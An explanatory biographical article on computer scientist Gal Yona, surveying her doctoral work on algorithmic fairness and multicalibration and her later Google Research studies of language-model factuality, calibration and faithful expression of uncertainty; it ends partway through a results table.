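# Gal Yona: from fairness theory at the Weizmann Institute to language-model uncertainty at Google Research

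## Education, career and collaborators

Gal Yona is a computer scientist who studies how to make large language models factual and honest about what they are unsure of. These models learn from a large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and they write by repeating the prediction. Yona is a research scientist at Google Research in Tel Aviv, where she works on factuality "with an emphasis on robustness and uncertainty", according to her staff biography. During her doctorate at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, she studied how to define mathematically what it means for a prediction algorithm to treat people fairly, and how to build algorithms that meet that definition.

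Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes, connects the two subjects. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecasts at that level are calibrated. If it rains on only 50, the forecaster is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Full calibration requires the same agreement at every other level the forecaster uses. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

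### Studies, doctorate and internships

Yona lists on an older personal page a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics from the Hebrew University, then machine learning at Cellebrite, then a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at Weizmann. She worked as a data scientist at Cellebrite, a digital forensics company, according to her speaker biography for the conference talk *How Fair Can We Be* (Yona, 2020).

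Her doctoral supervisor was Guy Rothblum, who received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009, spent three years at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley and joined the Weizmann Institute of Science in October 2016, according to the Weizmann Institute. His fields include cryptography, algorithmic fairness and differential privacy (a mathematical guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person), according to the Blavatnik Awards' *Guy Rothblum*. He and Yona published their first joint paper in 2018, and he co-wrote most of her fairness papers.

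In 2019 Yona was a research intern with Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley. That year Yona, Dwork, Rothblum, Michael Kim and Omer Reingold published a paper on ranking people from evidence about outcomes. The same five wrote *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021) and a sequel in 2022, according to the bibliography database dblp (*Gal Yona*). Kim, Reingold, Rothblum and Úrsula Hébert-Johnson had introduced multicalibration in 2018, which extends calibration to every group in a large collection of groups that may overlap. Kim also worked with Yona and Rothblum on a definition of fairness that takes people's own preferences into account.

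Yona's doctoral work also included a collaboration with the Clalit Research Institute that applied fairness for overlapping groups to medical risk predictions. Yona presented this work in the 2020 talk.

In 2021 she did a second internship, with Amir Globerson at Google Research in Tel Aviv. The following year they published a paper with Shay Moran and Gal Elidan on a cheaper way to collect training data, in which human annotators choose the better of two labels instead of finding the right one among many. The obvious method takes *k* − 1 comparisons to find the best of *k* labels, and the paper describes a natural class of problems for which a different method needs fewer.

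Yona received two awards in these years, a Google PhD Fellowship in machine learning (2021) and a Blavatnik Prize for doctoral students in computer science. The Blavatnik Prize, then in its second year, went to four recipients on 8 June 2022, according to Tel Aviv University's *Blavatnik Prizes for Computer Science Awarded to Doctoral Fellows* (2022). A jury from Tel Aviv University, Weizmann and the Hebrew University chooses the winners from doctoral students and recent graduates of all Israeli universities, according to the Israeli news site NoCamels.

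### Confidence scores for classifiers

Yona's move from fairness to uncertainty first shows in *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022), a short workshop paper from a Google internship. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, outputs a probability for each class. Practitioners usually take the largest probability as the classifier's confidence and ignore the rest. The paper examines whether the other probabilities also contain useful information, particularly when the classifier is given data unlike its training data.

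Write the probabilities in descending order as $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_k$. The paper compares four scores:

- the top probability, $v_1$
- the gap between the first and the second, $v_1 - v_2$
- the gap between the first and the average of the next two, $v_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_2 + v_3)$
- a score from entropy, $1 - H(v)/\log k$, where $H(v) = -\sum_i v_i \log v_i$ measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes

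An example in the paper compares two predictions over ten classes. Both give the same class a top probability of 0.9, but the first puts the remaining 0.1 on one other class, while the second spreads it evenly over the other nine. Yona and colleagues suggest that the first should count as more confident because it leaves only two candidates. The first also has the higher entropy score (0.86 against 0.76), but it has the smaller gap between the top two probabilities (0.80 against 0.89). The example therefore supports using entropy, but not looking past the top probability in general.

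To judge the scores, the paper borrows a decomposition from the literature on forecasting. Let $a$ be 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong, let $c$ be the confidence score, and let $T$ be the actual accuracy among all predictions that share the same score. Then

$$\mathbf{E}[(a-c)^2] = \mathbf{Var}[a] - \mathbf{Var}[T] + \mathbf{E}[(T-c)^2].$$

(The paper's formula uses errors instead of correct answers, and its entropy score is not subtracted from 1. Both need reversing for a score near 1 to mean high confidence.) The first term does not depend on the choice of score, and the last is the calibration error. The middle term, $\mathbf{Var}[T]$, is called sharpness and measures how much accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring predictions. Without such a difference the score is useless, as with the forecaster who says "30%" every morning.

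The experiment used Amazon reviews. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, had to predict a review's star rating from its text, and the test reviews came from people who had written none of the training reviews. There were three versions of the model, one with ordinary training (ERM) and two with methods meant to cope with changes in the data (IRM and GroupDRO). The paper also tried each score after temperature scaling, a standard correction that softens or sharpens all the probabilities by a single factor, which it tuned on reviews by familiar reviewers. Calibration errors for the two most interesting scores, averaged over three training runs, were as follows (lower is better):

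| Training method | Top probability, raw | Entropy, raw | Top probability, scaled | Entropy, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.71 | 2.70 | 1.99 | 1.42 |
| IRM | 17.08 | 8.30 | 2.71 | 2.06 |
| GroupDRO | 5.73 | 4.87 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

Entropy performs clearly better on raw outputs. After scaling, it keeps a small lead for two of the models, where it is also at least as sharp. For GroupDRO the order reverses, but the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The gap scores do worse than the paper's title might suggest. For the model with ordinary training, the simple gap still had an error of 10.38 after scaling, about five times that of the top probability.

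Yona and colleagues called entropy's success surprising and left it unexplained. One possible reason is that, with five classes, the entropy score is usually lower than the top probability (0.80 instead of 0.90 for a prediction split 0.9 to 0.1). It would therefore partly cancel the raw model's overconfidence, and temperature scaling would then remove most of its advantage, which is roughly what happened. The result comes from one dataset and one small model. Even in 2022, the practical lesson was limited to using entropy when there was no spare data for a correction.

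The distinction between calibration and sharpness has held up better than the ranking of the scores. In 2025 Amir Taubenfeld, Tom Sheffer and colleagues, including Yona, used confidence scores to weight a vote among many sampled answers to the same question. According to the abstract on Google Research's publication list, this cut the number of samples needed by over 40% on average, but the best-calibrated score was the least effective for weighting the vote. Voting depends on discrimination, a score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee.

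*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) adds that in yes-or-no classification with language models, a score also needs enough distinct values. Users accept or reject an answer depending on whether its score clears a threshold, and a score with only a few distinct values allows only a few thresholds, however well it ranks the answers. The choice between top probability, gap and entropy matters less here, because all three rank predictions in the same order when there are only two classes.

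### A fairness question about generated text

In *Surfacing Biases in Large Language Models using Contrastive Input Decoding*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to reveal differences in how a language model responds when part of its input, such as a person's name, is changed. With a classifier, one can change the name on a job application and see whether the decision changes. Free text is harder to compare because a model might give the same most likely answer for two names while the less likely answers differ a good deal, and random samples from each are difficult to compare. It was an early paper with Roee Aharoni of Google, who became one of Yona's most regular co-authors.

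The method takes two inputs, $x$ and a slightly altered $x'$, and generates text that is likely after the first and unlikely after the second. At each step the model assigns every candidate word $w$ a probability after each input. Call the difference between the two $\Delta(w)$. The method then reweights the first distribution:

$$\tilde{p}(w \mid x) \propto e^{\lambda \Delta(w)} \, p(w \mid x).$$

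The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the contrast, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary generation. The method adds each new word to both inputs before the next step, so the inputs differ only by the original alteration.

One word might have probability 0.40 after either input, while another has 0.30 after $x$ but 0.20 after $x'$. Ordinary generation that always picks the most likely word will choose the first one both times, which hides the difference. With $\lambda = 10$, the first word keeps its weight of 0.40 while the second rises to 0.30 × *e* ≈ 0.82, so generation picks the second instead. In one of the paper's examples, Flan-T5 completed a sentence about an aspiring doctor who failed a hospital interview. It ordinarily gave nervousness as the reason for both a woman and a man. At $\lambda = 50$, the reason became the wrong outfit for the woman and a lack of the required skills and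 experience for the man.

For the main test Yona and colleagues used a sentence about a software developer who failed an interview at a major tech company "because he" or "because she", and filled in the ten most common male and female names from the United States, Mexico and Egypt. Human raters marked a completion as biased if the reason it gave rested on religion, origin, sex, disability, appearance or a similar trait. The models were Flan-T5 and GPT-2, both with under 800 million parameters. These are the shares of biased completions when American and Egyptian men's names served as each other's contrast:

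| Contrast (λ) | GPT-2, American | GPT-2, Egyptian | Flan-T5, American | Flan-T5, Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The method was hardly needed for GPT-2, whose ordinary completions for Egyptian names already described the man as Muslim or black. Flan-T5 is more telling because it looked nearly even-handed in ordinary generation, but the contrast brought out reasons such as "had an accent that made him look like an immigrant". The pattern was weaker for Mexican men's names, reaching 0.26 at the strongest contrast.

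The figures depend heavily on the raters, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. In the paper's verbatim lists, Flan-T5's usual reason for American men was that the candidate "was too short". The raters evidently did not count this as a remark on appearance, although they did count GPT-2's "was too fat". Had they counted both, Flan-T5 would have lost its clean record for American names. At $\lambda = 50$, a difference of 0.1 in probability multiplies a word's weight by about 148, so a contrastive completion can be one that ordinary use almost never produces. The method is good at finding associations but gives little information about how often they occur. Yona and colleagues also warn that a search that finds nothing does not show that a model is fair.

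The paper also used the same tool to measure how much a small edit matters. The measurement is the value of $\lambda$ at which the two completions first differ in meaning by a set amount as $\lambda$ increases. A lower value means the edit has a stronger effect. Flan-T5 was quite sensitive to changes of form, such as doubled letters and added commas, which most users would expect to make no difference. Both models are now several generations out of date, and the numbers are of historical interest.

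### At Google Research

The biographies give neither a thesis title nor a date for the move to Google. The confidence paper of October 2022 and the contrastive decoding paper of May 2023 both list a Weizmann affiliation and credit an internship at Google. A later personal page, whose newest paper is a preprint from January 2024, lists Yona as a research scientist. This suggests that Yona started the job between spring 2023 and early 2024, although an affiliation on a paper can lag behind a job change.

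Most of Yona's co-authors from then on were new. Aharoni and Mor Geva wrote two papers with Yona in 2024, one on grading answers that are correct but less specific than the question allows, and the other on whether language models can express their uncertainty in words. The same year, Zorik Gekhman led a study, with Yona as second author, of whether fine-tuning a model on new facts encourages hallucination. Gekhman also co-wrote the 2025 paper on weighted voting. Amir Feder, a co-author of the 2022 confidence paper, worked on both papers with Gekhman.

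Yossi Matias is the most senior of the group. He worked at Tel Aviv University and Bell Labs before becoming the founding lead of Google's centre in Israel, and he helped lead Google Search for over a decade, according to Google Research's *Yossi Matias*. He co-wrote the 2026 position paper on metacognition with Yona. Metacognition is awareness of one's own uncertainty and the ability to act on it.

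## Fairness for many overlapping groups: the doctoral research

A prediction algorithm can have equal averages across groups and still treat people unfairly. Suppose a bank approves the same share of loan applicants from two neighbourhoods, but picks the people most likely to repay in one and picks at random in the other. Creditworthy people in the second neighbourhood lose out. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, that an algorithm must treat similar people similarly. This protects everyone, but it is hard to guarantee for people who were not in the training data. In most of her doctoral papers, Yona looks for a guarantee between group averages and Dwork's rule, one that covers many smaller groups and that an algorithm can still learn to meet from limited data.

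### Similar treatment for similar people

The 2012 rule needs a metric, a function $d(x,x')$ that gives the distance between two people for the task, from 0 (identical) to 1. A regulator might supply it. If $h(x)$ is the probability that person $x$ gets a favourable decision, perfect fairness means $|h(x)-h(x')|$ never exceeds $d(x,x')$.

In *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, Rothblum and Yona (2018) showed why perfect fairness is a poor target for machine learning. A very small group may be missing from the training data, and a classifier that mistreats its members will then look perfectly fair. They also constructed a task in which a simple rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair, but no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can do much better than guessing.

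The construction uses two metrics. Under the first, everyone has a hidden counterpart at distance zero with the opposite correct label, so a fair rule must be wrong half the time. The second metric has no such pairs. Cryptography prevents any efficient algorithm from telling the two metrics apart, so the algorithm has to give a nearly useless answer for both. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that the metrics are contrived. The result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but a restricted class of metrics might still allow one.

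Their alternative allows some exceptions. For two people drawn at random from the population,

$$\Pr\big[\,|h(x)-h(x')| > d(x,x') + \gamma\,\big] \le \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, two applicants at distance 0.05 may differ by up to 0.07 in their chance of approval, and one pair in a hundred may differ by more. This version does carry over to new people. Rothblum and Yona split the training sample into pairs, with each person in only one pair, and counted the violations. They proved that with enough pairs, every sufficiently simple predictor that is fair on the sample is almost as fair on the whole population. They also gave efficient learning algorithms for linear and logistic predictors, although the running time for logistic predictors grows exponentially with how sharply the prediction can change.

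The exceptions can all involve the same people. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population appears in just under 1% of random pairs, so a predictor could mistreat its members relative to everyone else and still meet the definition. The paper states that the definition does not protect individuals or small groups. It also takes the metric as given, though someone has to decide which people count as similar.

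### Multicalibration

Much of Yona's later doctoral work builds on multicalibration, which needs no metric. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017 preprint of a 2018 conference paper) defines it as requiring that, within every group in a chosen collection, the people who receive a score of $v$ have the outcome at a rate close to $v$.

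An invented example shows what this adds to ordinary calibration. A clinic predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have one, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated overall. The clinic also checks calibration among women, men, older patients, younger patients and older women, and accepts errors of up to 4 percentage points in each group.

| Patients | Number | Heart attacks | Actual rate | Score at first | After step 1 | After step 2 |
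|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Older men | 200 | 28 | 14% | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Younger women | 300 | 54 | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Younger men | 400 | 78 | 19.5% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The actual rate is 23.5% among women and 22.7% among older patients, both within the tolerance, so checks by sex or age alone pass. Only the check on older women fails, by 20 points.

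1. The clinic raises the score of older women to 40% and repeats all the checks. The older patients who still have a score of 20% are now all men, and their actual rate is 14%. The high rate among older women had hidden this error.
2. The clinic lowers the score of these men to 14%. Every check now passes.

The procedure always ends, because each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. If the scores for a fraction $w$ of the population are off by $e$ on average, shifting them to match the actual rate reduces the mean squared distance from the true risks by $we^2$. Step 1 reduces it by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, and step 2 by 0.2 × 0.06² = 0.00072. The distance cannot fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizeable corrections are possible. Because each correction reduces this distance, multicalibration also causes almost no loss of accuracy, unlike many other definitions of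 fairness.

With real data the clinic sees only a sample, so chance errors matter. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the number of examples their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. That number depends much more on group size and precision. By their formula, halving the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerated error multiplies it by about 45. The basic algorithm is also slow when there are many groups, since it checks each one in turn. There is probably no fast method for an arbitrary large collection, because finding a miscalibrated group is as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe is intractable.

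The guarantee covers only groups that someone has specified and that a program can identify from the available data. If the data contain nothing that distinguishes the qualified members of a disadvantaged community, multicalibration cannot help them. It also does not correct outcomes that reflect past injustice, as when lower salaries make repayment less likely.

It can also conflict with another common idea of fairness, that people with the same outcome should have received the same score on average, whatever their group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with two cities. Every day for ten days, a forecaster gives the first city an 80% chance of rain and the second a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the sunny days in the first city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than those in the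 second. They argue that this isn't a fault, since nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. They also accept that society may sometimes want to depart from accurate scores deliberately, for example after historical discrimination against a group.

### Two tests on medical data

Yona's work with Clalit, Israel's largest health organisation, tested this kind of correction on real patient data. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) examined two established risk calculators, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX for bone fractures (1,116,324 patients). They formed groups from combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both calculators were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for many of these groups.

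The team fitted the correction on 70% of the patients and tested it on the other 30%. For each group, they compared the average predicted risk with the actual rate. The correction reduced the variance of this measure across groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular calculator and 94.3% for FRAX. The standard deviation fell by about 89% and 76%, respectively.

Those large improvements apply only to groups of at least 5,000 people. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (2026) also notes that the study had no validation outside Clalit's own population. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* by testing on patients who differed from the training population in place and time or in migration background. The correction still reduced the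 average error by 71.8% and the variance by 70.7%. Several members of the original team also worked on this study. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) applied multicalibration to another medical problem and ignored groups below 0.1% of the sample to avoid fitting the correction to random variation.

The second Clalit project used the method for a different purpose. In early 2020 the organisation needed to know which of its members were most likely to die if they caught COVID-19, but it had no patient records to learn from. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020), in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, describe how the team, which included Yona, worked around this:

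1. They trained a model on Clalit's earlier records to predict severe respiratory infection or sepsis, using a sample of 1,050,000 members for training and testing.
2. They took the published Chinese death rates by age and sex and adjusted them for differences between the two populations.
3. They repeatedly shifted the model's predictions for each age and sex group until every group's average was within one percentage point of its target.

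Clalit began using the model in mid-March 2020, just before Israel's first COVID-19 death. Staff phoned the members at highest risk to explain the precautions, and doctors used the scores when deciding who could be treated at home. The team later checked the predictions against 4,179 confirmed patients, 143 of whom had died. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher score to the one who died 94.3% of the time. The paper compares it with the high-risk criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC):

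| Rule | Patients flagged | Deaths among those flagged, as a share of all deaths | Flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk of 10% or more | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| Model, risk of 5% or more | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |

At a 5% threshold, the model flagged far fewer people than the CDC criteria did but missed about 17 deaths instead of about 3. Age also accounts for much of the model's success. According to the paper's patient table, flagging everyone aged 70 or over would have picked out 13% of patients, including 82% of those who died, which is close to the model's performance.

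The project was a limited test of multicalibration. The team had planned to include groups with particular illnesses, but dropped them because of doubts about the Chinese data. The correction also matched only each group's average, a weaker property called multi-accuracy, and did not check every score level within the group. It still greatly improved calibration compared with the original respiratory model. Clalit had to use the model before anyone could test it on COVID-19 patients, which Barda and colleagues call the method's most important limitation.

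### Outcome indistinguishability

Calibration within groups is one way to check a set of predictions. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) considered what passing a much wider range of checks would involve. A "30% chance of surviving five years" is hard to verify for one patient, who either survives or doesn't, so the paper uses the predictor to simulate outcomes. In the simulation, a patient with a predicted chance of 30% survives with probability 0.3. The predictions are good if no test in a chosen collection can distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones.

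Formally, a test $A$ looks at a person $i$ and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. Let $o_i^*$ be the real outcome and $\tilde{o}_i$ the simulated one. The predictor passes if, for every test in the collection,

$$\big|\Pr[A(i,o_i^*)=1]-\Pr[A(i,\tilde{o}_i)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

In the clinic example, one test might accept a case whenever the patient is an older woman who had a heart attack. It accepts 4% of the real cases (40 out of 1,000) but only 2% of the cases simulated from the original score. Dividing this 2-point gap by the group's 10% share of patients gives the 20-point error found earlier. A collection of such tests, one for each group, checks every group's average. If the tests also take the score as an input, they can check each score level separately, which gives multicalibration.

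The paper defines four levels according to how much a test may see:

| Level | What the test may use | What passing requires |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The person and the outcome | Equivalent to multi-accuracy |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for that person | Equivalent to multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any other people it chooses | Can require a far more complex predictor |
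| Code access | Also the program that makes the predictions | The most demanding level |

At the two lower levels, a predictor only moderately more complex than the tests can pass them, however complicated reality is. With oracle access this can fail, because a test can use the predictor's answers in its calculations. If the predictor must solve easy problems for some people, the test can use those solutions to check slightly harder problems for others, and so on up to problems that the test could never solve alone. The test still needs little computation, but a predictor that passes must be able to solve the hardest problems.

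Dwork and colleagues conclude from this that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should be able to query the algorithm and not just see its past predictions. The proof supports the principle that queries allow stronger tests for the same computing effort. But it relies on specially constructed problems and on plausible but unproven assumptions about computational difficulty, so it does not show how often queries would expose faults in a real court's risk score.

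A predictor can pass every test and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance will pass, although it is wrong about every patient. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a limit on what anyone can learn from observation with limited computing power.

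### One predictor for every group

Calibration is only one measure of performance. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, considered others, including the share of wrong classifications. Their question was when a single predictor can do almost as well for every group as the best rule for that group from a benchmark set. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "agnostic" means that the learner assumes nothing about how the data arose.) If $L_g$ is the loss within group $g$ and $H$ is the benchmark set, the learned predictor $h$ must satisfy

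$$L_g(h)\le \min_{h'\in H}L_g(h')+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every group } g.$$

This is easy when the groups are separate, since each can have its own rule. When groups overlap, people in the overlap need one prediction that works for both, and for some measures of loss no such prediction exists. Rothblum and Yona give an example that combines accuracy with the similar-treatment rule from their 2018 paper. Groups S and T overlap, and everyone in the overlap has the outcome 1. The rest of S have the outcome 0, but the metric treats them as identical to the people in the overlap. Within T, the best choice is to predict 1 for the overlap. Within S, similar treatment carries more weight and the best choice is to predict 0 for everyone, so no single predictor is best for both groups.

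Their main result covers measures that give each person, taken alone, a unique best prediction. For these measures, the goal is always achievable if and only if that prediction depends only on the person's features and probability of the outcome, and not on the rest of the population. If the loss can also be estimated reliably from samples, an algorithm can find a suitable predictor, and the amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and benchmark rules.

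The proof uses outcome indistinguishability. The algorithm learns probabilities $\tilde{p}$ and then makes the best prediction for each person as if $\tilde{p}$ were correct. These predictions are therefore optimal for every group on outcomes simulated from $\tilde{p}$. For each group and benchmark rule, the algorithm includes a test of whether the rule does noticeably better than these predictions. No rule does so on simulated outcomes, and since the tests can't distinguish simulated outcomes from real ones, no rule does so on real outcomes either. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) applies the same reasoning to whole families of loss functions at once.

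The guarantee does not cover groups below a chosen minimum size. It also depends on its inputs. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wanted to harm a group could delete the features that identify it, or choose a benchmark set in which every rule is bad for that group. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) obtains the same kind of guarantee with a different method, which uses a graph that links possible labellings of the data.

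### From a score to a decision

Even a carefully corrected score will have some error, and people still have to act on it. Rothblum and Yona (2022) asked in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* how a doctor should choose whom to treat when the score may be wrong by a known amount.

Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the true risk is above 5%. This implies that the benefit of treating someone who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A patient has a predicted risk of 4%. If the score is perfectly calibrated, the doctor should not treat. If the score may be off by up to 8 points, the true risk could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. That is at most 5 points below the threshold but as much as 7 points above it, so the doctor should treat, because treating has the smaller worst case. The imbalance arises because a risk can't be below zero.

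Rothblum and Yona turned this into a general formula. For a normal threshold $t$ and a maximum error $e$, the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret is

$$\hat{t}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t\le e/2\\ 2t-e & \text{if } e/2\le t\le e\\ t & \text{if } e\le t\le 1-e\end{cases}$$

with a mirror image for thresholds near 1. In the example it is 2 × 5% − 8% = 2%. In the middle range, the doctor should carry on as if the score were correct. If only the average error is known, a few patients could have much larger errors and the threshold moves faster. With a normal threshold of 5%, an average error of 5.3 points is already enough to recommend treating almost everyone.

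They tested the idea on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. Adjusted thresholds gave better decisions when the model had little training data. With more data, assuming a large error made decisions worse, and the formula above was often too cautious even when given the model's actual maximum error. The version for average error did better. The model was poorly calibrated for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen. At some thresholds, using it for them was worse than using no model, but assuming an average error of 20 points effectively removed this harm. In practice, someone has to estimate the error in advance, and a bad estimate can make decisions worse.

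Later work examined how much miscalibration matters. When the stakes are bounded, the average calibration error limits the loss from trusting a score, but only loosely, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025). In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) give an example where an average error of 20 points does no harm, because the predicted and actual risks are always on the same side of the threshold. They propose measuring the largest loss the miscalibration could cause in any decision. With this measure, a user can judge whether a score is safe to trust as it stands, and Rothblum and Yona's formula gives a way to act when it isn't.

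The 5% threshold has to be chosen separately from either method, because it depends on how bad it is to miss a patient compared with treating one unnecessarily, and a calibrated score contains no information about that. Two hospitals with the same scores could reasonably set different thresholds, and a threshold that suits one group of patients may be wrong for another if the treatment carries different risks for them.

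## Can a language model say how sure it is?

The risk calculators in Yona's doctoral work give a probability with every prediction. A language model usually answers in plain sentences, so readers have to judge from the wording how much to rely on the answer. Yona (2025) recounted in the talk *Beyond Factuality* that her research on this problem began with a pattern in chatbot answers. Models asked when an obscure person was born tended to give a full date, even when repeating the question produced conflicting dates.

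One example is Mark Bils, an economist at the University of Rochester, who was born on 1 December 1958. In December 2023, ChatGPT gave three wrong birth dates for him, 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in the correct year. Yona suspected that models had learned to give birth dates in the usual format even when that made the answer less accurate.

A model could avoid this error by giving only the part it is sure of ("1958"), or by giving the full date with a hedge ("I think, but I'm not sure"). In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva wrote a paper on each approach.

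### Less specific answers

Standard tests of factual knowledge would mark "1958" wrong if the reference answer were a full date. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) proposed a test called GRANOLA QA (from "granularity of labels"), in which each question has several correct answers, ordered from most to least specific. The answers to where Leslie Ash was born, for example, are Clapham, London and England.

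The test gives each answer two scores. Accuracy is 1 if the model's answer matches any answer on the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$ for a match with the $i$-th answer and 0 for no match. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly informativeness falls as answers become vaguer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "Clapham" scores 1 for informativeness, "London" 0.61 and "England" 0.37.

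Yona and colleagues built the test from 12,452 existing questions. They used the public database WikiData to look up short descriptions of the people, places and works involved, and had Google's PaLM 2 write the less specific answers. They checked 124 questions by hand and found no factual errors, though a few answers were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer.

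They also proposed a way to produce such answers, called DRAG (decoding with response aggregation):

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
2. A language model states what the answers have in common, or "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

For the three Bils dates, this should give "1958".

Marking the same answers more generously raised PaLM 2's accuracy by only about 5 points with ordinary decoding, because the model rarely gave a less specific answer. With DRAG, the more generous marking raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. Instructing the model to say when it didn't know reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then declined about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for DRAG.

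DRAG also made some correct answers vaguer. About 20% of its answers were correct but not fully specific, compared with 5% under ordinary decoding. These figures imply that the share of fully specific correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%. Yona and colleagues report that informativeness rose overall, but by this estimate that holds only if a vaguer answer counts for more than about half as much as a specific one.

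Under ordinary marking, accuracy fell steeply as subjects became less well known, but under GRANOLA marking DRAG's accuracy levelled off. Yona and colleagues, who tested only PaLM 2, conclude that models have some knowledge of rare subjects, but in less detail. They acknowledge that some of this may be guesswork, since anyone can guess "Russia" as the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name.

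### Measuring whether a hedge fits

A less specific answer leaves out details that might still be useful as a lead. A hedge keeps them, but it helps only if it appears on the right answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a way to check this by comparing two quantities for each claim in an answer:

- **Decisiveness** is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. A flat statement scores close to 1, and "I think" lowers the score.
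- **Intrinsic confidence** is how consistently the model gives compatible answers. The researchers ask the question 20 more times and take the share of answers that do not contradict the claim. "August 4, 1961" does not contradict "1961", so extra detail does no harm.

The faithfulness of a response $R$ is one minus the average gap between the two:

$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\text{dec}(A_j) - \text{conf}(A_j)\big|,$$

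where $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the claims in the response. Suppose a model gives 1961 as someone's year of birth, and 8 of the 20 further answers contradict it. Its confidence is then 1 − 8/20 = 0.6, and its faithfulness depends on the wording:

| Wording | Decisiveness | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat "1961" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A hedge that readers take to mean 60% | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
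| A hedge that readers take to mean 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. The person's real year of birth plays no part in the calculation.

A simple average over many questions would favour models that are usually confident, because unhedged answers match high confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore use a score called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). They sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. A model that never hedges has an average gap between expressed and actual confidence of about 0.95 in the lowest bin and 0.05 in the highest, so it scores 0.5 overall, which they use as their baseline.

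But other uninformative strategies score higher. A model that hedged every answer at 50% would have an average gap of only 0.25 and score 0.75. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) write in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that uniform hedging gives users no signal, yet cMFG rewards it. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 therefore doesn't show by itself that a model's hedges follow its confidence.

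### The 2024 experiment

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested three Gemini models (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of 932 questions. PopQA asks about many obscure people and works, while Natural Questions consists of real user queries. The table gives the range of cMFG scores across the five models:

| Instruction to the model | PopQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 0.52–0.54 | 0.54–0.57 |
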